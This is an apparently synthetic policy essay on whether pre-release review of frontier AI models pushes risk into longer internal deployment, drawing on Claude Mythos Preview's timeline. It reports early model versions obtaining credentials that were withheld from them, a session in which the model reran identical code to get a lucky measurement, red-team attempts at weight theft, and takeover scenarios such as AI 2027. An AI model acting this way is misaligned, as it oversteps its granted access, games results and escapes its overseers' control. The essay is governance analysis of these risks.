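# Do Pre-Release Review Requirements for AI Models Push Risk into Longer Internal Deployment?

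## Internal use, review before release, and the claim to be tested

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies that build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually use a new one internally before customers can use it. Internal deployment, or internal use, means using the model for real work, such as writing the company's own code, rather than training or testing it. Pre-release review means any testing or assessment by a government or its delegate that the government requests or requires before a release. In 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States were already testing some models before release, and in June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest ones.

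Review takes time, during which the developer can usually keep using the model. Some people who work on AI safety therefore worry that review means a powerful system is used for longer where outsiders can't see it. Others reply that most of the harm starts when the public gets access, so a few weeks' wait adds little risk.

The argument goes back to January 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argued that testing before release suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but that a powerful AI model can hurt people who never bought it, even before it goes on sale. In April, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a book-length treatment by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025). Their main complaint was that almost nobody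 governed internal deployment.

METR called testing before release "likely a necessary measure" but thought it insufficient alone. The 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* takes the stronger view that delay itself can do harm, and tentatively advises against delaying public release unless development and internal deployment slow down too.

### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes its development in detail. Anthropic first trained the model on a large body of text and other data, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. During training, Anthropic saved snapshots of the model, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

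With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour check, during which only a small group could try the model and no one could use it in agentic tools, where a model runs commands and edits files by itself. A team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a model and let anyone who has them run it. Research leaders reviewed the results and lifted the block, and wide internal use of an early version began on February 24, 2026.

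Anthropic continued training the model after that, adjusting the training several times in response to what staff saw the model do, so the term "finished model" is imprecise. The company also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. On April 7 it announced a limited release to a small group of approved outside organisations that maintain important software and would use the model for defence. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because it feared that wide access would speed up attacks.

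The internal-only period runs from a model's first internal deployment to its first release to anyone outside the developer other than evaluators. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. For Mythos Preview, the internal-only period lasted six weeks, or somewhat less if one counts the outside pilot users who tried earlier versions. The April release ended that period but left the internal-public gap wide.

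A government can step in at several points on this path. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has agreements with developers to evaluate models before public release and assess them afterwards. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, adds a voluntary route. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is powerful enough to count as "covered", and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". This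 review would come before limited release, which on the Mythos Preview timeline means somewhere in the six weeks before April 7. Neither arrangement makes government approval a condition of the step Anthropic took on February 24.

Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, wrote Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. By then, staff may have used the models for weeks. But under the same framework, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and developers would have to log who did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If that limit covers ordinary work, a review could reduce internal use for up to a month. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the scope of the limit is uncertain.

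### How internal use differs from public use

The plainest difference is in safeguards. A public model is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, researchers often work with helpful-only versions that comply with any request, as Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They do so because the users are known employees, the company controls the surroundings, and safeguards can get in the way of research. Apollo adds that a company has less commercial motive to improve safety for its own staff than for customers, whose complaints damage its reputation.

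Access also differs. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface. Employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to other tools or have it direct other AI systems. The model may also be allowed to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Developers vary in how widely they share such access. Stix and colleagues distinguish access for the whole company, for chosen teams and for a few leaders. Narrow access makes an accident or a leak less likely, but it leaves fewer people able to notice problems or object.

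Developers also use internal models to write research code, generate training data and evaluate other models, all of which shape the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls these "privileged tasks" and cites Anthropic's figure of a fourfold mean productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. A productivity gain for individual staff does not imply an equal gain in the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one, but was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

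Outsiders see little of how companies use models internally. A public release soon produces user complaints, independent research and press coverage, whether or not the developer cooperates. Internal use produces none of these, and regulators mostly learn what companies choose to disclose or what newer reporting laws require. In 2025 Apollo acknowledged that its analysis was partly speculative because no public evidence showed what permissions internal systems had. Anthropic has since disclosed a little in its account of Mythos Preview. In several cases, early versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them.

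One real advantage of internal use is that the developer can watch the model closely and switch it off. The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only afterwards, through monitored internal use. Some internal use is therefore also a safety test, and a revealing one because long working sessions are hard to simulate, but it takes place on live company systems.

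### Risks before release and after it

Delay does not increase every internal risk equally, and it may hardly affect some. With theft, for example, METR pointed out that a model's weights are a hazard once the model exists, even if nobody uses it. Release does not remove that hazard, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) judge in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that stealing an internal model is likely no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder. But delay does change what a thief gains. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a rival state that wants to reach the front rank, rather than follow closely behind it, has to take models before their release. The longer the wait, the longer a thief would hold a model that no one else outside the developer has.

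Staff could also misuse the model. An employee or contractor with access to a helpful-only version could use it for a cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon, perhaps with outside help, or could tamper with the model itself. Staff keep their access after release, but during a long hold people outside the company have no comparable model to use for defence.

Inside company systems, a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developer intended) might sabotage safety research, copy its weights elsewhere or corrupt its successor's training data. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. Release does not end this exposure either, because staff keep using the model, but it adds thousands of outside users, some of whom may notice that something is wrong.

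Apollo's report concentrated on two dangers that depend more directly on secrecy. The first is that progress could speed up in secret if AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. Outsiders had been able to follow the pace of AI for a decade and roughly extrapolate it. They would lose that ability, and governments would be preparing for the wrong level of capability. The second is concentrated power, because a small group with sole use of far better systems could gain economic or political advantages before any institution knew there was something to check. Both scenarios concern systems well beyond those of April 2025, and the report based them on reasoning about the future, with little direct evidence.

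Misuse by customers begins with release. METR's examples were outsiders using a model for cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. A hold prevents these harms while it lasts, but if nobody fixes anything during a thirty-day hold, it only delays the misuse by thirty days. The benefit lasts if people use the time to improve defenses. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, including "universal jailbreaks", single methods that defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. AI Frontiers describes the internal period as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good one.

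### The claim in three parts

"Review pushes risk into internal deployment" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for all of them.

The duration claim is that review lengthens the internal-only period. The best support would be dated cases in which a developer was ready to release and waited only for the government. Longer internal-only periods for comparable models after reviews began would also support it. Reviews that run alongside the developer's own testing, or equally long waits where no government was involved, would count against it. The added time depends almost entirely on how much the review overlaps with that testing. If a 30-day review had started only when Mythos Preview was otherwise ready for its partners, its six-week internal-only period would have grown by about 70 percent, while a review within those six weeks would have added no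 time. The baseline also varies, since OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023 and more recent models have probably had shorter waits. A review after limited release cannot lengthen the internal-only period, though it can prolong the internal-public gap.

**The use claim: review increases the amount or sensitivity of internal use.** The comparison is with what staff would have done had release gone ahead, because they would have used the model in either case. A developer might, for instance, turn computing power meant for customers over to its own research while it waits. Charnock and colleagues list the figures that would settle the matter:

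- the share of the company's internal AI computing that goes to internally deployed models
- the tasks staff give them, and how long the models run without human steering
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews
- roughly how many employees have access, and at what level of seniority

If these figures rose more during a hold than they do after an ordinary launch by the same company, that would support the claim. Flat figures would count against it, and so would an enforced limit on staff access of the kind Axios described. Outsiders mostly lack these figures. Even the proposed disclosures might be too coarse, because they would give the computing share as an average over the month before publication, and a review of 30 days or less could easily straddle two such months.

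This claim does not depend on the duration claim. A developer that dislikes review might keep one model for internal use only and submit a weaker one. Sensitive internal use would then grow even though no release was delayed.

**The net-risk claim** is that the added internal risk exceeds the release risk avoided. It can be true only if at least one of the other two claims is true, since otherwise there is no added internal risk, but it could be false even if both are true. A serious incident during the extra weeks of a hold would support it if earlier release would probably have prevented the incident or limited the damage. A run of reviews that found nothing to fix would also support it. Dangerous flaws that reviewers caught and developers repaired would count against it, as would software that defenders patched in time.

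The risks of release and of internal use are hard to compare. Misuse by customers tends to leave victims who complain, while the internal harms that worry METR and Apollo are rare, potentially very large and easy for a company to miss or keep quiet about. The absence of publicly reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that internal use is safe.

The risk from a review's delay also depends on which version of the model is in internal use during it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, and nearly all, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. If that pattern is typical, a late review prolongs the use of the best-behaved version, and the average risk per week of internal use overstates the risk of the added weeks. This reasoning applies to accidents and misbehaviour, but much less to secret research progress or concentrated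 power, because a more reliable model is also more useful to the people with exclusive access to it.

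## How waiting for review changes a developer's incentives

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published *Beware delaying public deployment* in June 2026. By then Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview internally for four months without releasing it publicly, and the US government had just held up the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lifland worried that delays like these, though well meant, were widening the gap between internal and public models.

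### Lifland's argument

Lifland considers two catastrophes, takeover by a misaligned AI and takeover by an AI that serves one person or a small group. He describes the same loop for both. A company deploys an AI internally, where staff use it and it does AI research on its own. With its help, the company builds a more capable successor, then releases that successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and can, it then does so. Otherwise, the company puts it to work on research and the loop starts again.

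Lifland thinks checks at release come too late, even though the disaster happens after a release, because the successor's goals depend on the AI that did the research. Once a misaligned AI runs a company's research, he sees little chance of keeping what it builds away from the public. The successor might be so good at appearing safe that nobody notices a problem. It might outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, for instance in the political fight over its release date. It would also be extremely useful, so companies or countries in a race would want to release it. Even if they didn't, it could escape to outside computers, or a thief could steal the weights and release them.

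*AI 2027*, a scenario from the same group, gives an example. An AI called Agent-4 fully automates research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by that December, but a descendant of Agent-5 doesn't kill off humanity until 2030. Lifland argues that people would have to intervene before December 2027.

The chance that a release check will fail counts against waiting for it only if the delay does harm. Lifland lists several harms to the public. A wide gap between internal and public models makes both dangers in Apollo's report, unseen progress and concentrated power, more likely. It also leaves outside safety researchers with worse models to study and work with, and everyone without tools that might help people reason and coordinate. A limited release would preserve some of the benefits of a full one, but Lifland guesses that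 it would miss most of them, because it takes full public use to reveal a model's true capabilities and make society pay attention.

His recommendation therefore depends on how much good public access does during the weeks or months of delay, which is hard to measure. Someone could accept every step of the loop and still doubt that releasing a model a month earlier would alert anyone who wasn't already alert. There is less reason to doubt this if the delay lasts many months or the model does something plainly new.

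### What Lifland grants

Lifland calls his recommendation tentative. He thought the catastrophic risk from misuse of Mythos-level models was "quite low", but expected later models to pose real trade-offs. He thinks delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, but finds the effect unclear over one to five years, since gradual releases teach people what the models can do and let more defenders use them. He expects delay to be harmful in the longer run, because the worst dangers would then come from technologies not yet invented, and general preparedness would matter more than any particular defense.

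He also takes seriously the opposite strategy, in which developers always keep the public's models well behind the best ones so that defenders have much better models than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term, but it would be expensive, and companies would have to stick to it for years. If the public then got a much stronger model all at once, society might be less ready for it than after a series of smaller releases.

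Lifland concedes that releasing a model helps rivals, and calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Other developers can use a public model to automate their own research, or can train their models on its outputs. Either way, dangerous AI arrives sooner and the leading company has a smaller lead, which leaves it less time for caution. Developers could try to block research use of their public models, as Anthropic has begun to do, and Lifland guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this downside.

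Finally, delaying release may be a first step towards delaying internal use or development. Lifland finds this "very possible" and asks people with that plan to admit it, at least to themselves. This may be his most important concession for government review. An agency that reviews models before release gains the trained testers, secure access and working relations with companies that it would also need for reviewing internal use. But it might never expand beyond checking releases.

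### Duties that fall due at release

Lifland's worry about delay also applies to making developers liable for substantial harm, a proposal that involves no review. Internal use rarely harms outsiders directly, so the threat of a lawsuit would discourage release but not internal use. Any rule that burdens only release would have the same effect.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had already raised other objections to such rules in 2025, when he wrote about transparency requirements that would make a company publish safety information before releasing a model. He argued that releases are often rushed and already complicated. If a safety report can block the launch, he expected managers to press staff to finish it on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers to waste effort rushing work they could have done better at a calmer time.

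He also feared that the rule would mislead people about when models become dangerous. Greenblatt thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal use, at least until AI has large effects on the economy or an obvious military role. A requirement due at release implies that a model is harmless until then. Even officials and managers who know better might come to act as if that were true, because their procedures and deadlines are all set around the launch.

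The rule also leaves out models that a company never releases. This matters little while internal models are only slightly better than public ones, but a lot if they are more than a year ahead, at the 2025 rate of progress, and the company's engineers mostly manage teams of AI agents. Greenblatt would rather have companies report every quarter, or within a month or so of a release, with an extra duty to report on much stronger models that they have used internally for a long time. He has separate doubts about duties that begin at first internal use. He admitted that if a new reporting process is too hard to establish, attaching duties to releases could be the best available option.

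Only some of these objections fully apply to government review. Outside testers do much of the work in a review, so the company can't rush it alone, but it can rush the documents and model version it submits and pressure the testers to finish. The objections about the false signal and the lack of information about unreleased models apply fully. A company that never intends to release a model has no reason to submit it to a pre-release review.

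### What a week of delay costs

Greenblatt assumed that companies are in a hurry, and Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, explained why in a June 2026 essay quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). According to Ball, a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and the developer earns back "a significant fraction" of that cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote. He added that companies are building data centers on the assumption that they will have customers all over the world, and that nobody would build a $100 billion data center to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government.

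If Ball is right, a developer under review has a strong incentive to finish it quickly. This counts against the idea that companies would be content to wait while they have sole use of a new model. But the size of the incentive depends on whether competitors are delayed too, because a model's profitable months end when a rival releases something as good. If review delays every developer by the same 30 days, each model still has about as long before a rival matches it. A developer loses most when its own model waits and a competitor's doesn't, for instance because the competitor is abroad or has declined a voluntary review.

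Ball, who gave this account of the revenue window, works for OpenAI, which gains from short reviews. A week before Willison quoted the essay, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had hired Ball to lead a new policy team. By September he was its head of strategic futures. He acknowledged the dangers in a personal essay that month, writing that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

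The podcast host Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the incentive to reverse. As AI does more of the research, companies give up more by assigning staff to a launch, because the same people could be speeding up the next model. New releases may also anger the public if each one puts more people out of work. The leading company may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models for a few more months. Patel therefore fears that the leaders will stop releasing anything close to their best models.

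Some employees at AI developers already favor keeping models internal for safety reasons. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, Axios reported in November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models could be safely released. One option under debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

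Ball describes a company that depends on selling its newest model, while Patel describes one that has a better use for its newest model than selling it. The first company will try to shorten the wait for review. Review gives the second another reason to skip a release it was already inclined to skip, since skipping the release also avoids the review.

### Longer use, or longer use out of sight

Staff keep using a model after its release, so total internal use, meaning everything staff do with a model before a better one replaces it, includes more than use during the internal-only period. Suppose a company's staff use a model for 40 weeks and the company releases it after six. If a review delays the release by 30 days, the internal-only period grows from six weeks to about ten, but the total remains 40 weeks because the time during which both staff and customers use the model shrinks from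 34 weeks to about 30.

A delay of this kind excludes outsiders for four of the weeks in which the company has the model, but it doesn't give the company more time for AI-assisted research or a misaligned model more time to tamper with company systems. METR used image generators with their safeguards removed to illustrate why excluding outsiders matters. People who know that such a system can make lifelike pictures of any scene can learn to distrust pictures, but whoever has the system can fool people who don't know this.

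Outsiders can sometimes examine a developer's internal use of AI without waiting for a release. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so everyone else has to take much of the reasoning on trust. A public release would not have revealed this evidence either, because customers who test a model can't see what it does for the company's research. Release therefore reveals only part of what is hidden during internal use.

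Faster AI research makes each week that a model is hidden from outsiders matter more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes an assessment that found capabilities at Anthropic grew about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace lasted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Staff at Anthropic informally estimated the speed-up in their own work at about twelvefold. If so, a developer can now do much more research in four weeks out of public view than it could in 2024, whether or not a review caused the delay.

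Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* roughly estimates how much a government intervention widened the gap between Anthropic's best internal and best public models. It compares the two for each day from late February to late September 2026, using METR's chart of scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was about 5 points excluding the period when the intervention forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable, and 5.4 including it. The withdrawal thus accounts for roughly a twelfth of the average gap at this one company. Most of the gap had other causes, which could include slower kinds of testing and Anthropic's own decision to hold back Mythos Preview.

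### Whether a hold frees computing power

Total internal use could still rise if a company lends its researchers the computing power set aside to run the delayed model for customers. How much it could lend is unclear. Customers keep using the previous model during a hold, so the company frees only the extra capacity that the new model would have needed. The delay also reduces revenue, which pays for computing power later. If Ball is right about the data centers, long or frequent holds would eventually leave a company with less computing power for both research and customers.

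A simple model that Cotra uses gives a rough size for the effect. It treats research labor and computing power for experiments as equally important, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of either one. Suppose, for illustration, that a hold raised the computing power available for experiments by 20 percent. Discoveries would then come about 10 percent faster, and a 30-day hold would yield about three extra days' worth. Doubling that computing power would yield about twelve extra days' worth. The effect could matter, but without figures on how companies divide their computing power, it remains a conjecture.

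### Reviewing an earlier version, or reviewing in parallel

A developer that loses money every week it waits will try to have the review finished before it is ready to launch. The review adds no delay if it finishes no later than the other launch work. Patel lists that work as building filters and monitors, designing the product, arranging secure access through cloud partners, handling legal and publicity work, and extra training for skills that customers want but the company's researchers don't need.

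Only part of a review can take place while the developer is preparing a model for launch. Testers can measure early whether the model can plan a cyberattack, but they can't judge filters that haven't been built yet. A parallel review therefore works best when officials mainly want to know what the model can do, and less well when they want to test the product that customers will get. US officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the test more accurate but means less of the preparation can happen during the review.

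The developer could also submit a version from earlier in training. Discussing a different waiting rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that someone has to decide which version starts the waiting period. It could be the first version, the final one, or any version "sufficiently similar" to the one in use. If the first version counts, developers have reason to submit an immature model, and testers may spend their time on a model that nobody will use. If only the final version counts, fixing a flaw restarts the waiting period, so a developer in a hurry may leave small flaws alone. Counting any sufficiently similar version avoids both problems if somebody can judge similarity well, which is difficult for models that gain new skills late in training.

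Developers will also adjust how many versions they offer for testing. annawang rejected a rule that would pause further training while testers examined each version, partly because developers would then set aside fewer versions for testing. The same would presumably happen with review before release. Developers will submit many early versions if doing so is easy and shortens the wait, but only the last version if submitting early ones brings extra obligations.

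### Illustration: a review queue

Many early submissions could be a problem in themselves, because reviewers have limited time. The following figures are invented and are not an estimate of CAISI's capacity. Suppose a single team reviews one model at a time and needs 7.5 days for each, so that it can handle at most four in 30 days. Models arrive at random. The load is the share of the team's time that reviews take up, and a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

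average wait = load × 7.5 days / (2 × (1 − load))

With three submissions per 30 days, the load is 3 × 7.5 / 30 = 0.75. The average wait is 0.75 × 7.5 / (2 × 0.25), or about 11 days.

| Submissions per 30 days | Load | Average wait before review starts | Wait plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 days | 11 days |
| 3 | 75% | 11 days | 19 days |
| 3.6 | 90% | 34 days | 41 days |

Increasing submissions from 3 to 3.6 adds a fifth to the work but triples the wait. The review team can't save idle days for later, so models that arrive close together create a backlog, and a busy team has little spare time to clear it. At four or more submissions, the queue keeps growing.

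A single change in behavior would be enough to move from the second row to the third. If developers submitted early versions to save time, and one model in five then needed a second full review because it had changed too much, three submissions would become 3.6. All developers would then wait longer on average, even though each had acted sensibly.

Real submissions would not arrive purely at random. Competitors often launch close together, which would lengthen the queue, but reviewers could shorten it by booking dates in advance. The averages apply to a long period at the same load, so one busy month would not produce a 34-day wait. Adding a second team to share the queue would be a fairly cheap remedy, and would cut the average wait at 3.6 submissions to about one day.

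If the law lets developers release a model after 30 days whether or not anyone has looked at it, a long queue can't delay a launch beyond that date. Instead, reviews get shorter or don't happen, and the government loses some of the protection it wanted.

### Illustration: how far the public falls behind

The same delay leaves the public further behind when AI improves quickly. METR's evaluators measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If the best models inside a company improve at that rate, a delay of d days puts the public behind by an additional factor of 2^(d/110) in time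 horizon.

The best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours. Starting from there, an extra 30 days of progress would multiply an internal model's horizon by about 1.2, to about 33 hours, and an extra 120 days would multiply it by about 2.1, to about 58 hours. The 41 days that a model spends in the busiest queue above correspond to a factor of 1.3.

In practice, a company's models improve in jumps, each time a new one is ready. During a 30-day hold, the staff may have no better model than the one under review. The public is then a generation behind for 30 more days, and afterwards catches up until the next model appears inside the company. Averaged over many releases, the factor is the same, but the gap is concentrated in the weeks around each launch.

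The calculation uses only the doubling time, which seems to be the more reliable part of METR's work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the factor for 120 days between 2.0 and 2.3. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the figures of 27, 33 and 58 hours are much less certain than the ratios between them.

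It is more doubtful that the trend describes everyday work inside a company. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their staff use AI, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with estimates based on METR's trend. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. With slower growth, a 30-day delay would put the public behind by less than a factor of 1.2 on such work. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found that the pace of progress had doubled.

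## Releases delayed without a government review, from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos

Developers were already holding models back for months before any government asked to review them ahead of release. A review lengthens the internal-only period only if the developer would otherwise have released the model sooner. These voluntary delays are therefore the baseline for judging whether reviews lengthen that period, but few of them have well-documented dates.

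### When the wait begins

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. After it ends, staff start using early versions for real work. The company may then announce the model, give it to selected outsiders and eventually release it to the public. People who write about "the delay" tend to measure it between whichever two of these dates they know. The internal-only period starts when staff first use the model, a date companies seldom publish.

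OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the nonprofit Redwood Research, puts the lag at about seven months. OpenAI's staff used the model for about six of those months.

By the same essay's count, OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. The count runs from November 2023, by which time something called Q* existed inside the company, to o1's release in September 2024. But a research project can take a long time to produce a model usable for daily work, so the internal-only period was probably shorter.

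OpenAI announced o3, the next model in that line, in December 2024 and released it four months later, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026). That gap probably understates, rather than overstates, how long staff used the model before release, because they had it before the announcement.

Anthropic's dates can be just as ambiguous. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, in June and October 2024. The gap between training and release was two to five months if Amodei meant the June model, or six to nine months if he meant the October one.

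| Model | Start of the count | End of the count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| GPT-4 | First internal use | Public release, March 2023 | About 6 months |
| o1 | Q* in existence, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Public release, April 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | Access for METR's testers | Public release, August 2025 | 4 weeks |
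| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | Limited release, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |

Only the figures for GPT-4 (six months) and Mythos Preview (six weeks) count from first internal use. The GPT-5 figure is a minimum, because METR could hardly have tested the model before OpenAI's staff had it.

Buck and Anders believe competition has shortened the wait before release. They think companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and tests, and that OpenAI probably can no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. GPT-5.5 fits this view. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) listed it, under the codename Spud, among models still in development at the start of April 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), some staff at the chipmaker Nvidia tested it for several weeks before its release on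 April 23, so outsiders were using the model while OpenAI was still working on it.

Buck and Anders also expect a company that pulls clearly ahead to feel less pressure to release its models, an exception close to the one Patel fears.

### An estimate of two months

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, said that as of early 2026 top companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. This figure measures the lead of internal models, not how long a given model waited for release. The institute gave no source or calculation for it, and used it to argue that the government should have access to models that companies haven't disclosed.

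In Buck and Anders' essay, Buck guessed that a job at a frontier AI company would be about as informative as seeing everything he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. He was thinking chiefly of how companies train models to behave safely and how far their leaders can be trusted. He thought staff no longer learned about new models' capabilities much sooner than outsiders, so his guess can't support the claim of a two-month lead in capability.

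Other guesses by Redwood allow a rough check. At the start of April 2026, it put the time horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour for tasks that they complete 80 percent of the time. For the best internal models, it guessed a bit below two hours. That makes the internal horizon perhaps 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, horizons were doubling roughly every four months, so the lead in months is:

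lead = 4 × log₂(internal horizon / public horizon)

A ratio of 1.5 gives 2.3 months and a ratio of 1.8 gives 3.4 months, so the estimate of two months is a little low but not unreasonable. But nobody outside the companies had measured the internal models, so this is a comparison between two guesses.

Even with an accurate figure for the lead a company's staff have over the public, we couldn't tell how long the public waits for a given model, because another company's release can reduce that lead. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 58 days when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was equally capable, the public was then 58 days behind Anthropic's staff, although it still couldn't use Mythos Preview. If GPT-5.5 was weaker, the staff's lead kept growing.

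### How much staff use the models

A company can also have an impressive unreleased model that its staff hardly use. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and AI Frontiers reported that the public would not get it for months. Such a model could be an important sign of what is coming but still be too slow or specialized for everyday work.

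Anthropic uses Claude heavily in its everyday work. The company reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude also checks proposed changes for bugs and runs experiments. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

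How much faster this makes the company is disputed. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain in research output from it. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, then applied standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

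Redwood's estimate in early April was much lower, at about 1.6 times the productivity without AI for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. People who estimate how long their present work would take without AI usually give a large number, but that work now includes more of the tasks that AI makes easy, some of which weren't worth doing before. Redwood preferred to ask how much faster a person would have to work, without AI, to be equally well off. It also thought that AI-written code was sloppier than human code and that fewer people understood it, whereas Anthropic considered the quality roughly equal by the time it published its figures.

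Redwood guessed a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2 times for AI progress as a whole. Engineering is one part of research labor, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Better algorithms, which that research produces, account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest. Redwood made these guesses in the spring, before METR's October assessment found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled.

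The figures for code share and output cover every Claude model that staff used, including ones customers could buy, so they don't show how much work depended on a model that only Anthropic had. A March 2026 poll is more useful because it was taken during the six weeks when Mythos Preview was internal-only. Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with the model compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, but the poll is strong evidence that researchers relied on the model well before its limited release.

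Staff didn't treat Mythos Preview as a substitute for a colleague. In a smaller survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. Staff complained about its judgment, how it checked its own work, and how it handled vague, week-long tasks. In one session, after optimizing a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

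### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic delayed internal use of Mythos Preview by a day and its general release indefinitely. According to the system card, the company delayed internal use because early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal systems once staff connected it to them.

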